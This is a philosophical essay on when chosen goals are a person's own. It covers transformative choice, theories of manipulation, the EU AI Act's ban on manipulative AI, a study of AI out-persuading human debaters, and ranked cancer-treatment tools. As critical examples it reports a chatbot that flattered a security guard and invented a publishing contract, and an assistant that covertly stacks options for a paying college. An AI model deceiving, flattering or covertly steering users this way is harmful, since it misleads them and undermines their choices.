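We can't simply apply this standard for operations to ends. A patient authorises someone else to perform a particular procedure on her, often soon and often irreversibly, so she must understand it beforehand. People usually pursue an end for years and learn about it as they go. The surveyor knew little about teaching adults when she chose it, but she could have stopped after a term. It seems enough that she understood the important facts available at the start and could change course as she learned the rest.

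Ji's second example shows why the standard should cover only facts available at the time of the choice. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable. Within a few years, AI has automated simpler programming tasks, and competition for junior jobs has increased. Nobody deceived her, and she may have known everything important that anyone could have told her, so her disappointment does not show that the end was someone else's.

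### What nobody can know beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that for some choices, a person cannot know the most important fact in advance. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with a first taste of durian. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child can be both.

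Paul's best-known illustration is an offer to become a vampire permanently. Your friends have all accepted. They say that they love their new lives, but that you cannot understand what being a vampire is like while you are human.

In decision theory, a person should normally give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. A person can't do this with the vampire offer, because they can't assign a value to a life they can't imagine.

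Even if the guard knew all the values, the theory doesn't specify whether he should use his present ones or those he would have after choosing. Suppose he is thinking of leaving his job to write full time. By his present values, the security job is worth 6 and the writing life 4, so he should stay. But if he left, his values would change so that the job was worth 2 and the writing life 9, and by those values he should leave.

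The guard could ask former guards who left to write, and if nine out of ten were glad they had, he should surely take notice. But Paul argued that someone who relies only on such reports leaves her own perspective out of a decision about her own life. The vampires are also judging their new lives by their new values, as Beth did after the brainwashing.

Paul suggested that people can choose or refuse such a life based on whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. Someone can have this reason before knowing what she will discover. But it usually can't be the whole reason, since curiosity would be an equally good reason to try prison.

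In *Transformative Choices*, Ruth Chang thinks cases like Paul's pose no difficulty for the standard theory. In these cases, something that happens after the choice, such as an experience, changes the person. Chang contrasts them with cases in which making the choice itself changes the person. The guard might, for example, resolve to put poetry before promotion from now on. He doesn't need a publisher for this, and he knows what he is committing himself to, even though he can't foresee everything it will lead to.

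Whether or not decision theory can handle Paul's cases, authorship should not require people to foresee what their new life will be like. If it did, hardly any first-time parents would be the authors of their decision to have a child.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already argued that decision theory has limits of this kind. Her paper *Big Decisions* (2006) compares it to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her category of small decisions with a shopper facing a row of identical boxes of corn flakes. Deliberating would make no sense, so he picks one. With medium decisions, people evaluate the options.

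Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for a certain kind of big decision. Someone opts when she makes a choice that she knows will transform her and that she knows she can't reverse, and the life she turned down casts a shadow over the one she chose. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples was a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring the way his friends had. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy.

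She contrasted opting with converting and drifting. Suppose again that the guard leaves his job to write. He opts if he resigns knowing that he can't return, and still thinks now and then about the flat he could have bought. He converts if a book of poems overwhelms him one night and by morning he no longer sees staying as possible. He drifts if he turns down one shift to finish a poem, then another, until the firm stops calling and he notices that he has changed his life.

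Ji's description of conversion as coercive seems too narrow. Ullmann-Margalit's own German summary in *Opting* uses the word *Bekehrung*, which means religious conversion, and a religious convert may have had no contact with anyone who wanted to force her.

A person who drifts into a new life, rather than opting for it, may still be its author. Ji points out that the distinction concerns how someone enters a future, and that she may be satisfied with a life she drifted into or find one she opted for painful. Drifting can also involve thought. A woman might help a neighbour's son with fractions, then help two of his friends, and be running a small school ten years later. She never faced one big decision, but she had her own reasons for each small one. Her career seems at least as much her own as that of someone who chose teaching in an afternoon and never thought about it again.

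### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018), Agnes Callard says she thinks that people often work their way into new values. She rejects the idea that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change happens by itself. A review of the book in *The Philosophers' Magazine* finds this assumption in the literature on big decisions and transformative experience.

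Her account of becoming a parent is an example. As Thomason explains it in *Aspiration*, people imagine having children, try to learn about it, and spend time with other people's children to see what it would be like. A couple may at some point say "let's go for it", but that moment is part of a longer process and doesn't transform them by itself.

Callard calls this process aspiration. A review of *Aspiration* in *The Philosophical Quarterly* describes Gina, a college student wondering whether to take a course in music appreciation. Like Daniel with jazz, she has glimpsed something in music she doesn't yet care for, and she is dissatisfied with how little it moves her. She can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, because if she could, she would already value it.

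Callard argues that Gina has a good reason to take the course, even though her present tastes do not support it and her future tastes do not exist yet. Callard calls it a proleptic reason, one that Gina has in an incomplete form and expects to understand better later. Part of it appeals to her as she is now. For instance, she may admire a friend who loves Brahms. The other part is the value of the music, which she can't yet appreciate. She knows that her reason is inadequate as it stands, which is partly why she wants to learn.

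This differs from filling in a vague end, as the surveyor did when she chose teaching. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons*, learning to value something new can't be understood as satisfying values one already has. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because the surveyor may also have discovered something in her pupils' progress that "useful" never covered.

Callard's aspirants can seem rather joyless. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical essay on her book, objects that they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. The criticism is fair if it means that learners often enjoy something long before they understand it. Enjoyment, rather than respect for literature, presumably led the guard to write poems after a twelve-hour shift. But Callard's account can include this point, since enjoying a poem is one way of grasping part of its value.

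### Can an aspirant accept a ready-made end?

Gina can still be an aspirant even though she did not invent her course and a teacher will decide what she listens to and in what order. Someone who understands a value only dimly will struggle to plan her own way to it, so she needs teachers and examples more than other people do.

At first the end is hers only to a small degree, because she is relying largely on other people's word that there is something worth hearing. It becomes more her own as she starts to hear it for herself. If this is right, a person can take a ready-made end from a menu and become its author later, and anyone who looks only at the moment of choice will miss this.

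She must also be able to find out that the end is wrong for her. In a passage quoted by DemystifySci, Callard says that at some point it becomes appropriate to tell an aspirant either to try harder or to give up. People can judge this if they have relevant expertise and know her well enough. If a piano teacher tells every pupil to carry on, that advice can't help a pupil decide whether to stop.

The guard's chatbot had seen his poems, so it had some of the familiarity that Callard asks for. But Ji notes that AI systems can give personalised encouragement that rewards agreement over challenge. The invented contract was worse than ordinary encouragement because it suggested that he had already succeeded. An aspirant keeps working because she knows she has more to learn, and a poet has less reason to rewrite a weak line if he thinks a publisher is about to pay him 100,000 yuan.

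Suppose the guard had never read a poem until the chatbot suggested it, and the chatbot then flattered him for two years. Poetry could still have become his own end. If he had learned to hear why one line works and another doesn't, he would be like the kidnapped man who came to love the piano. He would have started because of the flattery but continued because of the poems themselves. If he wrote only for the next compliment, he was pursuing praise, and he would probably stop writing when the praise stopped.

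### Does AI advice only look like a choice?

Ji's main worry is broader than invented contracts. He argues that AI creates an "illusion of opting", in which people seem to make a meaningful choice about their future while losing some of the ability they need to make one. For example, a system ranks several professions for a school-leaver, and she applies for the first. She appears to have decided, but the ranking already reflected a view of what was realistic and desirable that she had no way to examine. Ji thinks this can happen even if she has plenty of options and feels no pressure.

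Ji calls the ability at risk "meta-capacity". The term builds on Arjun Appadurai's "capacity to aspire", which people develop through institutions, role models, stories and chances to experiment. That capacity is unevenly distributed, and Ji thinks that people with few trusted guides and little room for error are in the most danger. This fits the guard, who had no one in publishing to tell him that a 30% royalty was suspiciously generous.

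Ji makes a philosophical argument and presents no data for his claim that AI advice weakens people's ability to choose at unprecedented scale and intensity. His two opening examples can't show how often this happens. The guard's story is also weak support for the broader claim, because simple deception explains most of what went wrong. A dishonest publisher could have raised the guard's hopes in the same way.

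The student example raises a similar doubt, because a human careers adviser with twenty minutes and a leaflet on growing industries would also have ranked her options and assumed what counts as success, and might well have recommended computer science. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always shape people's aspirations. He thinks AI differs because it can compress many loose influences, which a person could revise, into one fast, closed path. This may be true of some users, but a chatbot may give others their first list of alternatives. Researchers could compare the two effects by randomly assigning school-leavers to a chatbot, a human adviser or neither, then asking them a year later which alternatives they had considered and whether they had felt able to change their minds.

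AI advice can reach far more people than most human advice. A widely used chatbot that never mentions nursing could affect who becomes a nurse across a whole generation, while a school adviser with the same omission affects one school. A chatbot can also talk with someone every night for months, which few human advisers would do. These differences are good reasons to pay attention to AI, but they don't show that its advice is worse.

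Ji proposes three requirements for AI systems and the institutions that use them. The first, existential honesty, is that a system should make clear what it can't predict, what values its advice assumes and which alternatives it makes less visible. The surveyor's assistant could have said that it took "useful" to mean helping people in her own town, and that it couldn't know whether she would come to love teaching. This would take little effort and directly address Paul's problem, but the statement would have to be specific, since people soon stop reading a standard warning. The guard needed ordinary honesty more, because whether a publisher has made an offer is a fact that can be checked.

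The second requirement, ecological rationality, is that advice should suit the circumstances in which a person will use it. A chatbot's recommendation may be one opinion among many for a well-connected user but the only guidance someone else has. A chatbot that considered this might have urged the guard to show his poems to a local writers' group and to telephone the publisher himself. The danger is that a chatbot adjusting its advice for a poor user will suggest only safe and modest futures. Ji warns against assuming that everyone can absorb mistakes equally well, but he gives no way to tell prudent advice from condescending advice.

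The third, counterfactual reparation, concerns the alternatives people lose by following bad advice. Ji wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind recommendations, give people second chances, and help them return to paths the advice led them to abandon. Such repair is easiest to imagine when the lost option is definite. If a college's system wrongly steered a student away from nursing, the college could offer her a place the following year. It is much harder to say what the guard would have done with those months. He has no claim to the contract the chatbot invented, but the company could at least pay an experienced editor to read his poems and tell him honestly what she thinks.

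## Tonya and Irving: where persuasion becomes manipulation

The guard's chatbot lied to him, which is clearly not rational persuasion. It is harder to judge someone who steers a choice without lying. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with two people, Tonya and Irving. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. The reasons he has given her have not convinced her, and he is unwilling to use force, so he looks for something in between.

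Suppose Tonya plans to take a job in Lisbon, and Irving wants her to stay and help run his bakery. Noggle lists ten tactics someone in Irving's position might try. Irving could, for example, charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the bakery's prospects, or nag her. He could make her feel guilty about leaving, or convince her that her friends will disapprove. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or keep bringing up whatever frightens her about moving abroad. He could let her know he will sulk if she goes. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, though the details matter. If Tonya were planning something seriously immoral, for instance, it might be fair to make her feel guilty about it.

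Raz thought that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If he was right, a goal that someone adopts through manipulation is less her own. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and none of Irving's tactics looks much like giving someone a list of options.

In a second version of the surveyor's menu, a college pays the assistant's maker for every volunteer teacher it recruits, and the assistant has access to the surveyor's old emails. They show that she likes explaining things, hates cold water and committees, and gets lonely working by herself. The assistant therefore lists teaching alongside the river, the charity board and the town's history. It leaves out the food bank because she might prefer it. Everything on the list is true, all four options are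 worthwhile, and she picks teaching. The words on her screen are the same as in the first version, where the assistant's only purpose was to help. We can call this version the stacked menu and the original the honest menu.

### Going around her reason

One natural definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses reason, leaves out what Irving does to Tonya. She thinks about his sulking and her own guilt, perhaps for days, just as the surveyor thought for a week. The hidden frames of ice-cream in the cinema would clearly fit the definition if such advertising worked, but Noggle thinks popular accounts wildly exaggerate its power.

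We could loosen the definition to cover any non-rational influence on a person's thinking. It would then include some of Irving's tactics, but also wearing a good suit to a job interview, since one suit is hardly evidence of how the applicant will work. It may even include a frightening picture on a cigarette packet. A defender of the definition can reply that fear is a rational response to lung cancer. That seems right, but we then need a way to distinguish rational appeals to emotion from manipulative ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

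The loosened definition doesn't cover the stacked menu either. The surveyor chose teaching because she likes explaining things and because some adults need help with arithmetic, and these are good reasons.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulation is hostile to reason but denies that it bypasses reason. On his view, a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons, intending her either to fail to do what she has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. This fits Irving's exaggerations well. Tonya weighs the bakery's prospects with great care, and her reasoning leads her to the wrong answer because he inflated the figures.

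Whether it fits the stacked menu depends on whether running a food bank would have suited the surveyor better. If so, the assistant used her good sense to lead her to the second-best option. If teaching really was best for her, she did the right thing for good reasons and did not fall short, although the assistant treated her in exactly the same way. It would be odd to have to find out how much she would have enjoyed running a food bank before criticising the assistant. Noggle raises the further difficulty that philosophers distinguish several kinds of reasons. The surveyor responded perfectly to the reasons she was aware of.

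### Hiding the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the case where Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement, since the tactic would fail if she noticed it. It also covers some uses of framing, as when a surgeon who favours an operation says that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die. But it doesn't cover nagging, which is almost impossible to miss.

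Some philosophers reply that manipulation requires the manipulator's intention to be hidden. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. Yet when a teenager nags her parents for a new phone, they know exactly what she intends.

With the stacked menu, the surveyor can see the four suggestions but not why the assistant chose them, and she could not easily find out. Her case therefore seems to meet the definition. But the honest menu seems to meet it too, because she could not see why that assistant chose its four either, and so does most advice, because most people who give it don't explain how they arrived at it. Asking about hidden intentions works better here, because she assumes that the assistant's only purpose is to help her, which is true of the honest menu and false of the stacked one.

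Suppose the assistant had said above the list that a college pays for recruits and that the list favours teaching. The influence would no longer be hidden, and she could make some allowance for it, but she could only guess how much. She would know that something might be missing, but not that it was a food bank. Naming the omitted options would be much more useful, though the assistant might as well put them on the list.

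### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 Noggle defended a view of manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, and a person who lays a guilt trip produces more guilt than the occasion deserves. The standard for attention is that people should not dwell on what matters less to the choice. So if Irving keeps returning to the loneliness of a first winter abroad, he may be manipulating Tonya even if everything he says about it is accurate.

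Irving's sulking is a problem for this account. If he really will sulk, and Tonya values his company, he is putting pressure on her, but she has no false belief and perhaps no misplaced emotion. Faden and Beauchamp, writing with Nancy King, described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The three authors placed such cases between persuasion and coercion and called them manipulation. Pressure can't account for all manipulation, though, because Iago puts none on Othello, and most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation.

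The stacked menu puts no pressure on the surveyor, since nothing happens to her if she closes the window, but it does trick her. People who ask an adviser for suggestions normally take the answer as an honest attempt to help them. She believes this about her four suggestions and is wrong, although each one is accurately described. If the college sent her a leaflet listing only its own classes, the leaflet would also omit the food bank, but it would not mislead her, because nobody expects a college to advertise food banks. So trickery seems to deserve more weight here than covertness, because the same omission can be harmless or deceptive depending on what the reader has been led to expect.

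Noggle more recently proposes defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which covers both tricks and pressure. A trick produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets someone to act against her better judgement. The definition fits Tonya if she gives in to nagging while still thinking Lisbon is the better choice. It fits less well if she stays because she has decided, perhaps correctly, that a friendship is worth more than a job.

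Others doubt that any single definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting someone's vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, and cases have these features to different degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. This is sensible advice for menus, because whatever we call the stacked menu, the surveyor can complain that the assistant chose its suggestions for the college's benefit and let her think it had chosen them for hers.

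### Not caring about the reasons

Michael Klenk looks instead at the manipulator's attitude. On his account, someone manipulates a person if he tries to influence her by some method without caring whether it reveals reasons for her to do what he wants. When Irving nags, he does not care whether nagging shows Tonya any reason to stay, and he would just as readily use another method that worked equally well.

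This account is useful for thinking about machines. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform and keeps whatever increases some target, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. It may settle on a message that makes people feel guilty, although nobody decided to use guilt. Whether this is manipulation depends on how much intention manipulation requires. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says she is sorry for manipulating you but did not realise she was doing it. The strangeness suggests that manipulation must be intentional. Kate Manne offers a counterexample in Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan does not consciously intend it.

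Klenk can avoid much of this dispute, because an algorithm can run without regard for reasons whether or not it has intentions, and its designers can be careless about how it works. His account gives a plausible verdict on both of the surveyor's menus, since the honest assistant looked for things she might have reason to do, while the stacked one looked for whatever would make her pick teaching. An assistant trained only to maximise sign-ups could produce the same stacked list without anyone planning it, just as a writing assistant could favour one opinion without its makers intending it.

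We also have to apply the test to what the assistant left out. Its description of teaching revealed good reasons to teach, but leaving out the food bank concealed a reason to do something else.

The job applicant in the good suit is a problem for Klenk too, since the applicant probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals a reason to hire him. Klenk could accept that dressing up is harmless manipulation. Cohen says something similar about the small non-rational influences that put nervous people at ease. But if manipulation can be this innocent, showing that a menu is manipulative doesn't show that anyone has been wronged.

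### The crowded subway car

The assistant's maker could argue that every menu leaves out nearly everything a person could do. If the honest assistant may omit the food bank and the ship's cook, then the stacked one may leave out options too.

Defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive ways of getting people to make better choices, often argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so the manager might as well put the salad there. Noggle's encyclopedia entry replies with a story about Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that everyone is bound to bump into everyone else. Jones notices a rival for the job near the door and bumps him out onto the platform just as the doors close, so that the rival will be late. Somebody was going to bump into the rival anyway, but this doesn't excuse Jones for doing it on purpose and for that reason.

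Similarly, the surveyor's list was bound to be incomplete, but it didn't have to omit an option because she might prefer it. The honest assistant's omission of the food bank was like passengers jostling one another when a train brakes. The assistant that stacked the list left out an option because she might prefer it, which is comparable to what Jones did.

The story doesn't show that all deliberate selection is wrong. A considerate passenger who is about to lose his balance might deliberately fall against a suitcase rather than a child. A considerate assistant might leave out the river because the surveyor has told it that she hates cold water. Choosing four suggestions at random would avoid steering her, but it would also waste her time with unsuitable ones such as lion-taming. A good selection is made for a reason that concerns her and that the proposer could tell her without spoiling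 the selection's effect. Leaving out the river because she dislikes cold water meets this standard, but leaving it out because she might have chosen it doesn't.

Suppose no college is paying, and the assistant stacks the menu because it predicts that the surveyor will be happiest teaching. Renzo would still object. Someone who manipulates another person for her own good has taken up her happiness as his end, but he has not left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The surveyor would have less to resent than if a college were paying. But she asked for ideas, and the assistant could have given her the full list and said which option it favoured.

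A stacked menu can interfere with a person's options or with her beliefs about them. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist is not fooled but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man tampers with the officer's beliefs, but he only arranges the psychiatrist's situation so that she has no choice. The firm's form, with its three posts, constrained the surveyor in the same way. The assistant's menu is more like the lie told to the officer, because the food bank remained open to her and only her view of her options was distorted.

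Sarah Buss argues that manipulation has little to do with autonomy, since a manipulator normally relies on his target to make her own choice. She adds that people often manipulate each other in harmless and even valuable ways, as in courtship. Her argument shows that the surveyor did choose to teach. But a choice can be more or less one's own, and a person who misunderstands where her options came from is in a worse position to judge them. If the surveyor learns about the college's payments, visits the food bank and still decides to keep teaching, the stacked menu gives her little reason to doubt that the goal is hers.

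### Where European law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must thereby cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

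The clause about a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken can't by itself serve as a test of whether the choice was her own, because all successful advice meets it. If the surveyor's twin rings to tell her about the food bank, and she decides to run one, the call has caused a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

What "otherwise" means also depends on the comparison. If the assistant had suggested nothing, she would never have thought of teaching, so even the honest menu changed her decision. The stacked menu changed nothing compared with the honest one, because both had the same four options. Only a list that included the food bank might have led her to choose differently. We have to decide what she was entitled to expect from the assistant before we can say what difference the manipulation made.

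The Act therefore relies on the concept of an informed decision. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that such a decision requires knowledge of the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. They adopt the consumer-law principle that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content to stop people noticing other content. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the stacked menu does this.

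The lawyer also wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate the surveyor. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because the techniques earn rewards in training. They exclude incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the system's maker has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. This is closer to Klenk's view than to the view that manipulation must be intentional, because carelessness can count against the maker.

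But the case would fail the harm requirement. Significant harm means a serious effect on someone's physical or mental health or finances. Under the guidelines, its significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water until somebody has a heart attack. The ban would cover that chatbot even if its maker had intended only to promote healthy habits. Spending three evenings a week on fractions is not a harm of this kind, and neither is missing out on a food bank.

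If the security guard had lived in Lyon, his case would have been less clear. His chatbot gave him false information for months, and he put time and hope into it. Under the guidelines, a system that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards. One could argue about whether an invented contract, percentage and meeting place were still incidental, and whether his disappointment amounted to significant psychological harm.

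The threshold is high because companies that break the ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and because the Commission says the prohibitions should be read narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice.

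The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper (2025), a system engaged in it may appeal to both reason and emotion but explains its objectives and how it works. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms. The stacked menu would not qualify, because the assistant says nothing about the college, but it would not be illegal under this article either. Much of the influence on people's goals is likewise too secretive to count as lawful persuasion but too mild to ban. The Act protects people from serious injury, and a goal can become less a person's own without injuring them in that way.

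### Out-arguing the champions

Giving reasons has so far seemed the innocent alternative to manipulation. Irving would have done nothing wrong if his arguments had convinced Tonya. But he could produce only a few arguments at a time, and she could think about each one before replying. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied a persuader without Irving's limit.

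They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, then chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it. The conversations typically lasted about fourteen minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

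The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted them and how far AI was ahead.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

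The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points after the coaching.

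In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p.

### Does accurate information explain it?

The evidence only partly supports the reassuring explanation that AI persuades people by telling them more true things. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

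Across the groups of humans and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded people more, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Within conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. How strongly participants suspected a partner of making things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

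So the amount of information seems to explain much of AI's advantage, but its accuracy does not. These findings are tentative because the percentages come from only thirteen group averages, and the experiment that slowed AI down changed the length of its messages along with their speed and content. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people might assume that anyone with so much to say has a strong case. The surveyor would have little to complain about if a long list happened to include the argument that mattered most to her, but more if its length had impressed her.

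### Can an argument be too persuasive?

An influence isn't illegitimate just because it is persuasive. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number persuades practically everyone who follows it, and nobody needs to be protected from it. It persuades them because it is sound. If it had a gap, careful readers would find it and stop being persuaded.

This suggests that it is better to ask whether an influence would have worked as well with bad reasons than to ask how well it works. In the experiments, bad reasons apparently would have worked as well, or nearly as well. But this applies to the human persuaders too, since the number of claims they made also predicted their success. If persuading better than the debaters made AI's influence illegitimate, then persuading better than random online workers should make the debaters' influence a little illegitimate too, which is hard to believe.

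Klenk's account raises a different worry. The AI systems and the debaters were instructed to argue for a position whatever its merits, as barristers are in court. We accept this from barristers because everyone knows that they speak for one side and that an opponent will answer them. A person alone with a chatbot hears no opponent. If the surveyor's assistant makes thirty-seven true claims in favour of teaching and none for the river, it skews the choice by selecting reasons, as the stacked menu did by selecting options.

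The power to persuade is not itself a fault, but it makes such faults worse. A lorry driver has more reason than a cyclist to check the mirrors. Similarly, a proposer who can change many people's minds in a quarter of an hour should take more care to check whether the claims are true and whether any options are missing.

It would be different if people could not resist at all. The European Commission counts as manipulative some techniques that people cannot control or resist even when aware of them. Nothing in the experiments was that strong. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans, so more than half of those who talked to AI still did not support it. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked people for their opinions again. Among those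 who answered, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments concerned policy opinions and small donations, not decisions about how to spend ten years. A single conversation would probably not have kept the surveyor teaching for two years if she had disliked it. But people can make lasting commitments based on opinions that fade. If she had signed up for a year's training on the evening she read the list, she would still have been bound by the contract after she lost her enthusiasm.

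Her week of thinking away from the screen was therefore a sensible precaution, since it let her consider the suggestions at her own speed. She could also have asked the assistant to argue for the river as hard as it had argued for teaching. Asking for the three best points in favour of each would have been better still, because a person can check six claims in an evening.

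## Ranked cancer treatments: when the ranking already contains an end

The surveyor's four suggestions were unranked, so the chooser had to decide for herself which was best. Many people who propose options also rank them. A ranking needs a standard, and that standard may not be the chooser's. She could then check every claim on the list, find nothing false or missing, and still serve somebody else's end.

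The ethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, saw this danger in Watson for Oncology, a tool that IBM marketed to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, quote her account of how it worked. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson, which could also draw on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It took details such as the patient's age, type and stage of cancer and test results from the medical record, and the doctor checked them and added anything relevant. Watson then listed treatments in three coloured sections: green for recommended, amber for consideration and red for not recommended.

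The ranking was based on disease-free survival, or how long patients live without their cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but these did not determine the order. Fortune (2016) reported a demonstration with an imaginary patient who had a 7.4-centimetre breast tumour. The details it mentions, such as her hormone receptors and general health, are all medical, and none concerns what she wanted from treatment.

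Patients want particular things from treatment. A doctor writing on an IBM blog described a woman who asked for the best treatment that wouldn't cause nausea or hair loss. Her daughter was getting married the following month, and the woman cared most about enjoying the wedding.

McDougall's ideal was shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together in light of what the patient values. She warned that if a tool's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor determining what is best for the patient.

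### Three treatments and two patients

An example with invented numbers shows how much the standard matters. Suppose there are three treatments for the same cancer. For each, we know the percentage of patients who are alive and free of cancer after five years, and patients' average rating of their quality of life over those years, from 0 to 100.

Owen is 44 and has two children at primary school. He gives survival 70% of the weight and quality of life 30%. Ines is 79, lives alone up two flights of stairs and wants above all to keep living there. She gives survival 40% and quality of life 60%. Owen's score for treatment A is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40, which is 68.

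| Treatment (invented figures) | Disease-free after five years (%) | Quality of life (0–100) | Owen's score | Ines's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 68 | 56 |
| B | 70 | 70 | **70** | 70 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 62 | **74** |

A ranking by survival puts A first and C last. Owen does best with B and Ines with C. Neither disputes any of the medical figures.

Ranking by survival gives survival 100% of the weight, which is as definite a view of what matters as Owen's or Ines's. It would do no harm to patients who give survival more than 75% of the weight, because with these figures A comes first for them anyway. B comes first for anyone between 50% and 75%, and C for anyone below 50%.

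The scores have values built into them too. Somebody chose to measure these two things and not, say, how far the patient has to travel. Averaging quality of life over five years would also hide the timing that mattered to the mother of the bride, for whom a week of nausea next month was worse than a week in the autumn. And a violinist may refuse any treatment likely to numb her fingers, whatever its score.

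Oncologists have broader scoring systems than Watson's. CHIBE's *The Need For A New Patient-Centered Decision Tool For Value-Based Treatment Choices* describes one from the American Society of Clinical Oncology that combines efficacy and toxicity into a single score and adds bonus points for benefits such as symptom relief and quality of life. This score would probably suit Ines better than one based on survival alone, but somebody still has to decide how many points a year without nausea is worth.

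### Talking, labelling and adjusting

One reply to McDougall is that the ranking doesn't settle the choice of treatment, because the doctor can still talk to the patient. ecancer quotes Somashekhar, an oncologist who studied Watson in India, as saying that the decision will always belong to the treating oncologist and the patient. Di Nucci and colleagues likewise distinguish handing over a decision from asking for advice. But they add that Watson advised doctors by producing its own ranked list of treatments, so a doctor could gradually go from consulting it to obeying it.

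The conversation worked for the woman with the wedding because she told her doctor what she wanted. Ines might say nothing. If C appears in red, she may think it is dangerous, when the only objection to it is that fewer patients survive. Her doctor may not mention C at all.

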